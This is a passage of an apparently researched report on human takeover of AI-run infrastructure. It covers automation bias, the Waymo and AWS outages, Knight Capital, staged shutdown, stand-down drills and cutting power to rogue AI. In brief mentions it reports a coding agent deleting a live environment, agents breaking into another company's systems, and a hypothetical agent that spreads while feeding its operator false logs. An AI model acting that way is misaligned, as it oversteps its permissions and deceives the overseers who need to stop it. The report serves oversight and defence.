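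Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over without warning lacks that picture. In the chlorine overdose example, the operator had just under 20 minutes to decide, which is barely enough time to build it.

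Watching the automation doesn't keep people ready either. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and someone must notice when the alarms fail. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took over an hour to notice that theirs had failed. Having operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

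Bainbridge built this argument from earlier studies and did not test it as a whole. She warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant are often its former manual operators, whose skills make the arrangement look safer than it will be once they retire.

### Takeover times on the road

Much of the data on takeover comes from self-driving cars that alert the driver to take over in situations they can't handle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the alert and the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

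An earlier analysis that they cite covered 520 results from the literature and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with results ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which used almost the same data, found only one value above 8.7 seconds. Each value is an average over a group of drivers, and some individuals are much slower. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an experiment without urgency in which takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

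Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, which may not be enough for most people in real traffic. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. More time helps only up to a point, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. In the road tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles warned the driver only about half a second before they left their lane.

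The danger can also continue after a driver's first input. Wang and Zhou analysed recordings of ordinary driving with systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For these cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if their speeds stayed the same. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

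This is a good reason to keep automatic protection active for a while after a person takes over. It doesn't show that people drove worse than the system would have, because a car that is closing in will keep doing so until someone brakes hard enough.

The driving times don't apply directly to a control room. A driver can see the road and handles a familiar machine, while an operator sees the process only through instruments, which may be what has failed. But operators have professional training and colleagues, and they often have minutes to respond. The driving times are most useful as a lower bound. If people need several seconds to take over a car on a road they can see, no plan should expect an operator to take control of a plant any faster. As in driving, some operators will probably take much longer than most, and there will probably be a delay between an operator's first action and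 real control, because both effects depend more on people than on cars.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 took over from the autopilot almost immediately but still lost the aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot was a conventional one that did not use AI. BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, published its final report in 2012.

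At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, so the speed readings were wrong. The co-pilot flying the plane said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. This takeover would rate as excellent on the measure that driving researchers use.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds, but the crew never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft climbed and slowed down. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds, and by 2:10:49 the pilot had lowered the nose and steadied the wings. Two seconds later, the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot raised it. The aircraft climbed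 to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

The captain had left the cockpit for his rest period and returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Around that time, the measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the stall was at its deepest and the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. About half a minute later, the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, but the speeds became valid again and the warning resumed. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

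BEA concluded that the crew recognised neither the approach to the stall nor the stall itself. The co-pilot in the left seat was experienced, with 6,547 flying hours, 4,479 of them on this type of aircraft. But in the previous six months he had flown 204 hours and made only nine landings, and the autopilot presumably did most of the flying in between. This fits Bainbridge's argument well, although the misleading warning might have confused a well-practised crew too. A single accident also can't show how often crews fail in this way, since crews that cope with the same fault attract far less attention.

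### When the AI's advice is wrong

An AI adviser could have offered a diagnosis within seconds, which would have helped if the diagnosis was right. But people often follow an AI's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Some of the clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

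| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

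*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares participants' accuracy before and after they saw the AI's opinion. They interpreted X-rays first and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. The smaller losses suggest that committing to a judgement first may help, though the tasks differed too much to be sure.

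Companies often plan to send a case to a person when the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on such questions. One form of help let them see the model's answers. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but brought no statistically significant gain on those it got wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. A person who sees the AI's answer is therefore a weaker check than one who works from the instruments alone.

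Similar experiments with licensed plant or grid operators are much scarcer. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant and divided participants into four groups of 23, one of which had AI support. Most participants were chemical engineering students, and the average age was 25. This sample can show how novices respond to alarms, but not how years of monitoring affect experts. Compared with radiologists, control room operators may learn of a bad decision sooner, from the plant's response, but they have less time to think before making it.

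### Too many requests at once

In San Francisco, a human fallback for Waymo's AI-driven taxis failed because too many taxis needed it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark.

Waymo gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

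Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It later told city supervisors that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any given time for its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). Even if all 70 had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars to look after, though the 829 were not necessarily all on the road at once. City officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more in Waymo's data (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

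At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service at 6 p.m. In a filing, San Francisco cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. According to a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. This delay made blocked streets harder to report while the number of them was growing.

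Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. His explanation fits the backlog, but CBS News reports that mobile service also failed and that cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's account leaves this out. If so, the power cut both increased requests and disabled some of the links needed to answer them, and extra staff could not have helped the cars that were out of contact.

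A utility can estimate in advance how many people it needs for such an event. Suppose one operator looks after ten pumping stations, each run by its own AI. Taking over a station takes 15 minutes, and a station can run on its last settings for an hour before harm occurs. If each AI fails independently about once a month, the chance that another one fails during a takeover is only about 0.3 per cent, so one operator seems ample. But if a telecoms fault stops all ten at once, the operator can save four of them within the hour. The number of operators needed is at least

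number of stations ÷ (time to harm ÷ time per takeover) = 10 ÷ (60 ÷ 15) = 2.5

so the utility needs three. Alternatively, one operator is enough if each station can safely run by itself for 150 minutes. The estimate assumes that operators can deal with stations in any order. A commentary by Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

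Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and make fewer requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo's remedy will help in the next power cut, but reserve staff could also help in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Such reserves may be worth having, since Waymo cars stalled again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor then asked for statewide rules, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.

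### Keeping operators able to take over

Bainbridge's simplest remedy for fading skills is to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She reported no trial of it, and the case for it rests on the general finding that unused skills fade. The loss of efficiency can be small. Half an hour of manual running in every 12-hour shift would reduce the steam saved by Yokogawa's AI controller from about 40 per cent to about 38, ignoring the time the distillation column needs to settle. The AI can stand by to resume control if the operator makes a mistake. But operators would practise only in normal conditions, not in the abnormal ones they will face when they have to take over.

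Operators can practise taking over in simulators. Bainbridge says a crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general strategies with rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. Flying magazine reports that BEA called for significant improvements in initial and recurrent crew training after the loss of flight 447. The accident shows why rehearsing a single scenario may not be enough. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but the aircraft had already stalled by the time he returned to the cockpit.

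Better displays could shorten the time an operator needs to understand the situation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that grid operators need to see the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation. Bainbridge went further and wanted the computer to decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Many learned models can't meet this condition. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions, one of the first AI decision tools in a transmission control room, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets them choose. Choosing between plans probably keeps people more involved than approving a single one, but the idea still needs testing.

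Displays can fail along with the AI. Bainbridge cites a proposal to wire the main readings directly to the control room and use software displays only for detail. She also wondered whether operators learn less about a process when a display makes information too easy to absorb.

In a staged handover, the automation gives up control gradually or keeps the plant steady while the person gets ready. Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The same reasoning suggests that in a plant, a backup controller should take over first, and the operator should follow after having time to assess the situation. The operator then decides what to do next, which people do much better than catching a failure within seconds.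 This works only if the backup can keep the plant steady for long enough. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

### Does human approval make an AI safer?

Many organisations treat human approval as the main safeguard for AI, and some laws require human oversight. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) calls such oversight crucial for the grid.

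Good arguments support this view. A dispatcher may know that a crew is still working on a line that the records list as clear, and no model can account for a fact that nobody has entered. Approval also makes someone answerable for the decision. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating human variability only as a liability, because training, procedures and automation all rely on people to adapt them to circumstances. In November 2026, the air traffic controllers adapted in this way when they worked with whatever radio and radar remained.

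The case against requiring human approval is strongest for processes as fast as a protection relay, but it is also strong where approval has become routine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of human control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. The California ISO's analysts used to have about three and a half minutes for each outage request. If an AI gave the same staff ten times as many items to approve, they would have about 20 seconds for each, which is too little time to find a subtle error.

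Some measures do seem to make approval more careful. *Check the box!* summarises flight simulator experiments in which people showed less automation bias if they were responsible for overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those who were taught about the bias and encouraged to verify the system also did better. Adding a second crew member made no difference, so requiring a second person's approval may not fix a weak check.

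Approval is therefore most useful when decisions are few, there is time to investigate them, and the person has information that the AI lacks. Reviewing planned outages a day ahead can meet all three conditions. The switching rule and fixed limits are better protection for a chlorine pump, because approving each adjustment meets none of these conditions. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommend testing people and AI together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. To measure how well its approvers perform, a utility could mix wrong recommendations into a simulator session and count how many its operators reject. It should not do this in live operation because, as Bainbridge warned, operators stop trusting a computer whose failure rate has been raised artificially.

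## How is a malfunctioning AI stopped, its actions undone and service restored?

When a detector, a switching rule or an operator indicates that an AI must give up control, somebody still has to limit or stop the AI, repair what it has already done, and later judge whether it can run the plant again.

### A response in steps

Most anomaly alarms are false, and every full stop puts the plant on its fallback, so it makes sense to match the response to the evidence. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this from operations research. Each warning signal has a trigger, and each trigger leads to an action that engineers fix in advance. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the AI gets a shorter list of permitted actions. If the signal stays past the threshold, the system reverts to a conservative policy. If the risk still remains high, a person must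 authorise each action before it takes effect.

The signals include the remaining safety margin, anomaly scores and the number of times the AI has hit the same limit. Repeated hits are easy to overlook because an AI that requests the maximum permitted chlorine dose every few minutes breaks no rule, even though either the limit or the AI is wrong.

In Dai and colleagues' main example, an AI decides how much stock a warehouse orders. If its orders swing much more than customer demand, the system falls back on an old rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level. For power grids, they suggest a cautious redispatch of power stations, then automatic protection and, in extreme cases, controlled load shedding. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this on a running system.

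Cybersecurity adds two harsher steps, which are to revoke the AI's access and to isolate it from the network. At the water works, the whole sequence might look like this:

| Step | Trigger | What the AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the allowed actions | The anomaly score crosses its threshold | Set doses within 10 per cent of yesterday's |
| Revert to conservative settings | The alarm lasts for three more readings | Nothing, while the ordinary chlorine loop runs the pump |
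| Require approval | The AI has lost control three times in a day | Propose doses to an operator |
| Revoke access | The AI issues a command outside its authority | Nothing, because its passwords and keys no longer work |
| Isolate | Commands keep arriving after that | Nothing, because staff have unplugged its network link |

The steps also help locate the fault. If the chlorine alarm continues long after the ordinary loop has taken over, the AI is probably not the cause, and staff should check the analyser.

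A plant must be able to skip steps. If staff waited nine minutes after each step to see whether it had worked, they would reach isolation 36 minutes after the first step, but overdosed water reaches the town in 30 minutes. An AI that exceeds its authority should therefore lose its access immediately, even if there was no earlier alarm.

Several of these steps have to work without a person. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) accordingly recommends a written policy that assigns responses to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) The practices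 are voluntary and mainly for companies that train and test very capable agents, but the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. One example incident is an agent moving physical equipment without authorisation.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This is a sensible trigger for infrastructure too. In Ohio in 2003, operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. A plant that restricts its AI whenever the monitor stops reporting would avoid that mistake, but it needs a reliable monitor to avoid restricting the AI too often.

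Someone also needs to be responsible for each step. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems*, an unattributed online guide, lists small actions to prepare in advance, such as disabling one capability instead of the whole system. It warns that without them, people end up arguing about who is allowed to shut something down.

### What it takes to stop an agent

An AI agent that works through software consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that connects the model to accounts, files and tools. To stop it, staff have to end its processes, cancel its credentials and halt the jobs it has already started. Taking only one of these steps can leave the agent's work running.

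Suppose an agent at a water utility plans the night's pumping. By 10 p.m. it has placed 40 commands in the SCADA scheduler and started two smaller agents to watch the tanks. If an operator closes the agent's program, it can't make new decisions, but the scheduler will still carry out the 40 commands, and the two smaller agents may keep issuing their own. Changing the agent's password may not help immediately, because many systems let an open session continue until it expires. The scheduler may also run the commands under its own account, which the new password doesn't affect.

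It is usually safest to block the agent's route to the equipment first, because that works whatever is still running. In a Simplex design, the switching program is the only such route, so it can block all the AI's commands and hand control to the backup at the same moment. The three agencies similarly recommend routing software agents' network traffic through one monitored gateway. Once the route is blocked, staff can revoke the agent's credentials, end its processes and go through its jobs with less time pressure.

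Some of the agent's jobs will be half finished when it is stopped. If the agent has turned off pump A and was about to start pump B, cancelling everything leaves the town with no pump running. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand, for each type of job, whether to finish it, reverse it or pass it to an operator.

Staff also need to preserve evidence before they wipe or restart anything. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary of the agencies' practices, lists what to keep, including the model, the environment it ran in, the network logs and the actions that controls rejected. The practices also call for pausing similar agents, because they may share the fault. That is right in principle, but a utility that runs the same model at ten pumping stations would then need to take over all ten at once, so it should check that it has enough operators before it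 adopts such a rule.

### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill" to test whether an organisation can stop its agents. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. Under this proposal, agents would get no access to systems until they had passed the drill, and they would take it as a team because tests of single agents can miss what several can do together.

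The article names the two conditions but sets no measurements. For an agent that runs equipment, these seem the most useful:

| Measure | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Time from the order to the agent's last action | Short enough for the fallback to prevent harm |
| Attempts to log in with each old credential | All refused |
| Jobs and scheduled commands still active | Only those that an operator has taken over |
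| Messages between agents after the order | None |
| Plant readings during the handover | Within their limits |

Stop controls matter most when an agent does not follow the order to stop, perhaps because it is stuck in a loop or has misread the order. A test in which the agent stops when instructed does not show that the controls would work in those cases. A utility can test them by replacing the agent with a small script that ignores the order and keeps sending harmless commands. If any command gets through, the controls still depend on the agent following the order.

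Drills should stop an agent while it is doing real work, since an idle agent is easy to stop. They should also include slow tasks such as replacing credentials. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests that organisations ask how long it would take to replace every credential, human and non-human, and when they last did so in practice rather than on paper.

Passing every monthly drill for a year is weak evidence that an AI can be stopped reliably. If stopping fails 22 per cent of the time, there is still a 5 per cent chance of passing 12 drills in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 successful drills in a row. A utility can run 59 drills on a copy of the system in a few days, but the copy probably has its own passwords and schedulers, so some drills have to take place on the live system.

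### Undoing what the AI has done

Stopping the AI leaves its changes in place. To reverse them, staff need a log that records the old value of each changed setting as well as the new one. Dai and colleagues want the log entry for every escalation to state the condition of the system, the trigger, the action and the reason for the action. The same kind of entry would also work for the AI's ordinary commands.

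Staff then work backwards through the log, undoing the latest action first. If the AI opened a valve at 9:00 and started the pump behind it at 9:05, undoing the actions in their original order would close the valve while the pump was running. Even in the right order, undoing an action can be a mistake if conditions have changed since. A chlorine dose that suited the river yesterday might be too low after a night of rain.

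Software teams limit how much they may have to undo by releasing a new version in stages, first to a few machines and then to the rest. A faulty model at one pumping station does less damage than the same model at 50. But each stage has to include enough sites and last long enough for the fault to appear. If a fault appears on average once every 100 days at a given station, a week at one station has about a 7 per cent chance of revealing it, and a week at ten stations about 50 per cent.

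Many teams add automatic rollback, in which a program restores the last good version when errors increase. This is fast, but the earlier version must still exist and still work with the surrounding systems, which may have changed.

Physical actions often can't be undone. Staff can discard overdosed water while it is still in the tank, at some cost, but once it has left, they can only warn people and flush the mains. The AI can have more freedom with actions that leave time for correction, while actions that don't should have a strict limit or require a person's approval. Adding a delay can make some of those actions correctable too. If water normally spends 30 minutes in the tank, a tank twice the size gives staff another 30 minutes to correct a mistake.

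### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it could not stop a program quickly, and its attempt to roll back the software made the problem worse. The program was ordinary trading software, not AI. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

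Knight had written new code for a trading scheme that was to open on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. On that server, the setting still activated Power Peg. The function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function.

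The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began e-mailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server sent out millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders, because it never registered when a customer order was complete. In about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares and ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $6.65 billion.

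Senior staff noticed the positions building up as the market opened, so slow detection was not the problem. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display Knight's limits. The account where the positions collected had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. At that morning's average rate, trading would have passed the limit in about a second.

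Knight's technology team instead looked for the cause while the system kept trading. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to malfunction as well. The previous version was unsafe to restore, although it had caused no trouble for years.

Staged release did not help either. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the scheme that used it did not start until 1 August, so the early stages probably tested very little.

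The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting would have been easy to justify, because a broker that stops trading loses business but harms few people. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its technicians searched for the fault. It also paid $12 million to settle what the SEC called its first case under the rule on brokers' market access.

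### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage over the internet, and many companies and public services depend on it. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in its conventional automation cut off a major database service in Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an almost minute-by-minute account.

Computers find the database through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into network addresses. One program at AWS regularly writes a new plan of addresses, and three identical programs in separate locations apply the plans. That night, one of the three was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, a newer one was in force, and it overwrote that one. Another of the three was deleting old plans at the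 time, and it deleted the plan that the late program had just applied. This left the database's directory entry empty, and the automation could neither repair it nor apply another plan.

Three independent copies did not prevent the failure, because it was caused by the way they interacted. Belter and Głąbowski propose that telecom networks run a second check immediately before a change is made. Such a check might have caught the stale plan.

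The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. AWS reports that its teams responded immediately, and by 12:38 a.m. they had traced the outage to DNS. By 1:15 they had repaired some internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery, and by 2:25 they had restored the directory by hand.

That fixed the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but normal service did not return for customers until the afternoon. During the outage, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it now tried to reconnect to them all at once. This took so long that requests expired before the system reached them, and it queued new attempts behind the old ones.

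A smaller example shows why such a queue never clears. Suppose 1,000 pumping stations reconnect at the same moment to a server that handles five requests a second, and each request expires after a minute. In the first minute, 300 stations succeed. The other 700 try again, but the server first spends another 140 seconds processing their expired requests. By then, the new requests have expired too. If the stations had taken turns, all of them would have reconnected within 200 seconds.

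AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers began at 4:14 a.m. to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 the servers were under management again. A backlog of network settings then delayed the connection of new servers. Automatic health checks treated the delay as a failure and removed healthy equipment from service until engineers switched off automatic removal at 9:36. AWS lifted the last limits at 1:50 p.m. and puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m.

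Restoring service was thus harder than stopping the malfunction and took nearly five times as long. A utility that rehearses only the switch to its backup would have no experience of restoring service. AWS has since announced tests of the recovery process and a cap on how much capacity the health checks can remove at once.

### A disruption linked to a coding agent

AWS had a much smaller disruption in December 2025, and it is disputed whether AI caused it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* quotes these people as saying the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needed two people to approve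 its changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were too broad.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for viewing costs in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, it told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result.

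The two explanations are more compatible than they sound. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the damage, whatever the agent decided. But if the Financial Times's sources are right, an engineer with the same permissions would probably not have deleted a live environment to make a change. The damage would then have required both the permissions and the agent's choice. Under either explanation, a rule that two people must approve each change does not protect an operator's equipment if the agent can use an account exempt from the rule.

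Amazon has not published its internal review, so nobody outside the company can check the details. AWS promises public reports only for events that affect customers broadly and significantly, and this one evidently did not qualify.

The three cases compare as follows, with all times measured from the start of the harmful activity:

| Case | Detection | Malfunction stopped | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|
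| Knight Capital, 2012 | Around the market's opening, after 89 minutes of unheeded e-mails | About 45 minutes | Not stated in the SEC's order |
| AWS, October 2025 | Immediate, according to AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| AWS, December 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | 13 hours according to press reports, "brief" according to Amazon |

At Knight and in the October outage, people knew within minutes that something was wrong, but the harm continued while they looked for the cause. AWS took 50 minutes to find it. A fallback that can start before anyone knows the cause saves that time. Detection can also be the slowest part. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*.

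### Cutting the electricity

If every other method fails, one can in theory cut the power to the computers that run the AI. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American authorities could not do this both quickly and legally.

Their paper concerns an AI that has escaped its operator's control. It leaves out ordinary malfunctions, in which the AI still has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. The paper's sequence of six responses starts with monitoring, followed by voluntary disconnection from the network, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by the data centre's operator, and compulsory disconnection by the companies that carry its traffic. They put a power cut last because it is the most costly and least precise response.

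In one example, a medium-sized firm adapts an agent from a licensed model and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, and there is no complete list of the credentials the agent has created for itself.

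Before cutting the power to a malfunctioning AI, somebody would have to find the computers running it. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so many more buildings could house it, and they are smaller and less conspicuous. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

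Cutting a data centre's grid connection may also fail to shut it down, because data centres have backup power to keep them running through a blackout. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

If the firms involved refuse to stop a malfunctioning AI, Colgan and colleagues think going to court is the realistic option and cutting off its grid power is a weak fallback. They add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

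The earlier responses might all fail together from a single cause, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. A developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the monitoring may be compromised, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause all of these problems by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible.

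Most AI that runs infrastructure is far easier to stop. A utility can switch off a controller in its own cabinet within seconds, provided that the valves and pumps then go to a safe position or the backup has separate power. If the AI runs in a vendor's data centre, the utility can unplug the link at its own end without asking permission, unless the backup or the staff's own access to the plant uses the same link. Cutting the grid supply to a data centre would be useful mainly against an agent that had broken into the utility from someone else's computers. Even then, the power cut could do damage, because other customers may share the building and the sudden loss of a large data centre's demand can disturb the grid.

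### Returning control to the AI

A switching program can return control to the AI automatically after a brief disturbance, but after a malfunction the AI should stay off until someone has found the cause. AWS made this distinction in October 2025. Its automatic health checks were not faulty, so it turned them back on the same afternoon, once the servers they depended on had recovered. It disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide and said the automation would stay off until engineers had corrected the flaw.

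An AI's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, so finding the cause of a malfunction requires evidence from other sources. According to National Law Review, the agencies' practices call for people to verify the key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them. Under these practices, staff then rebuild the system from verified copies of the model, its software and its settings. Only restarting the system could bring back the original fault.

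Engineers then replay the incident to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught it. They feed the plant's recorded readings into the new monitor and note when the alarm sounds. For the chlorine overdose, it would have to sound within 15 minutes of the first excess dose. Testing how the repaired AI would have managed the plant requires a simulator that starts from the same conditions, because recorded readings do not respond to the AI's commands.

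Passing the replay shows only that the system can handle the same incident again. In October 2011, a Knight Capital trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for preventing only that exact problem and not asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Ten months after the first incident, another of its systems sent wrong orders. Engineers should vary the replay, for instance with a smaller overdose, a different sensor fault or a second failure at the same time.

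The AI can then run in shadow mode, in which it receives live readings and calculates commands while the backup runs the plant. Engineers compare the two sets of commands and investigate large differences. Shadow running is safe and good at revealing frequent errors, but a month of it will probably miss a fault that appears once a year. It also has the same weakness as a replay, because the AI never has to deal with the results of its own decisions.

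Only giving the AI limited control can test that. The water works might let the AI adjust the dose by up to 5 per cent on weekdays, when senior staff are present, and widen the range after two weeks without an alarm. A utility with ten stations could begin with the one that has the largest tank, where dosing errors take longest to reach customers. Before each extension of the AI's control, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs and means of stopping the AI all work, as the agencies recommend before any restart.

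Someone also has to sign for the decision and record the remaining risk. Some risk will remain, particularly if the investigation found only a probable cause. The manager may then reasonably choose to leave the AI in an advisory role. At a plant where the old controller uses only slightly more chlorine, the savings from closed-loop AI may not justify the risk of another incident.

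## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

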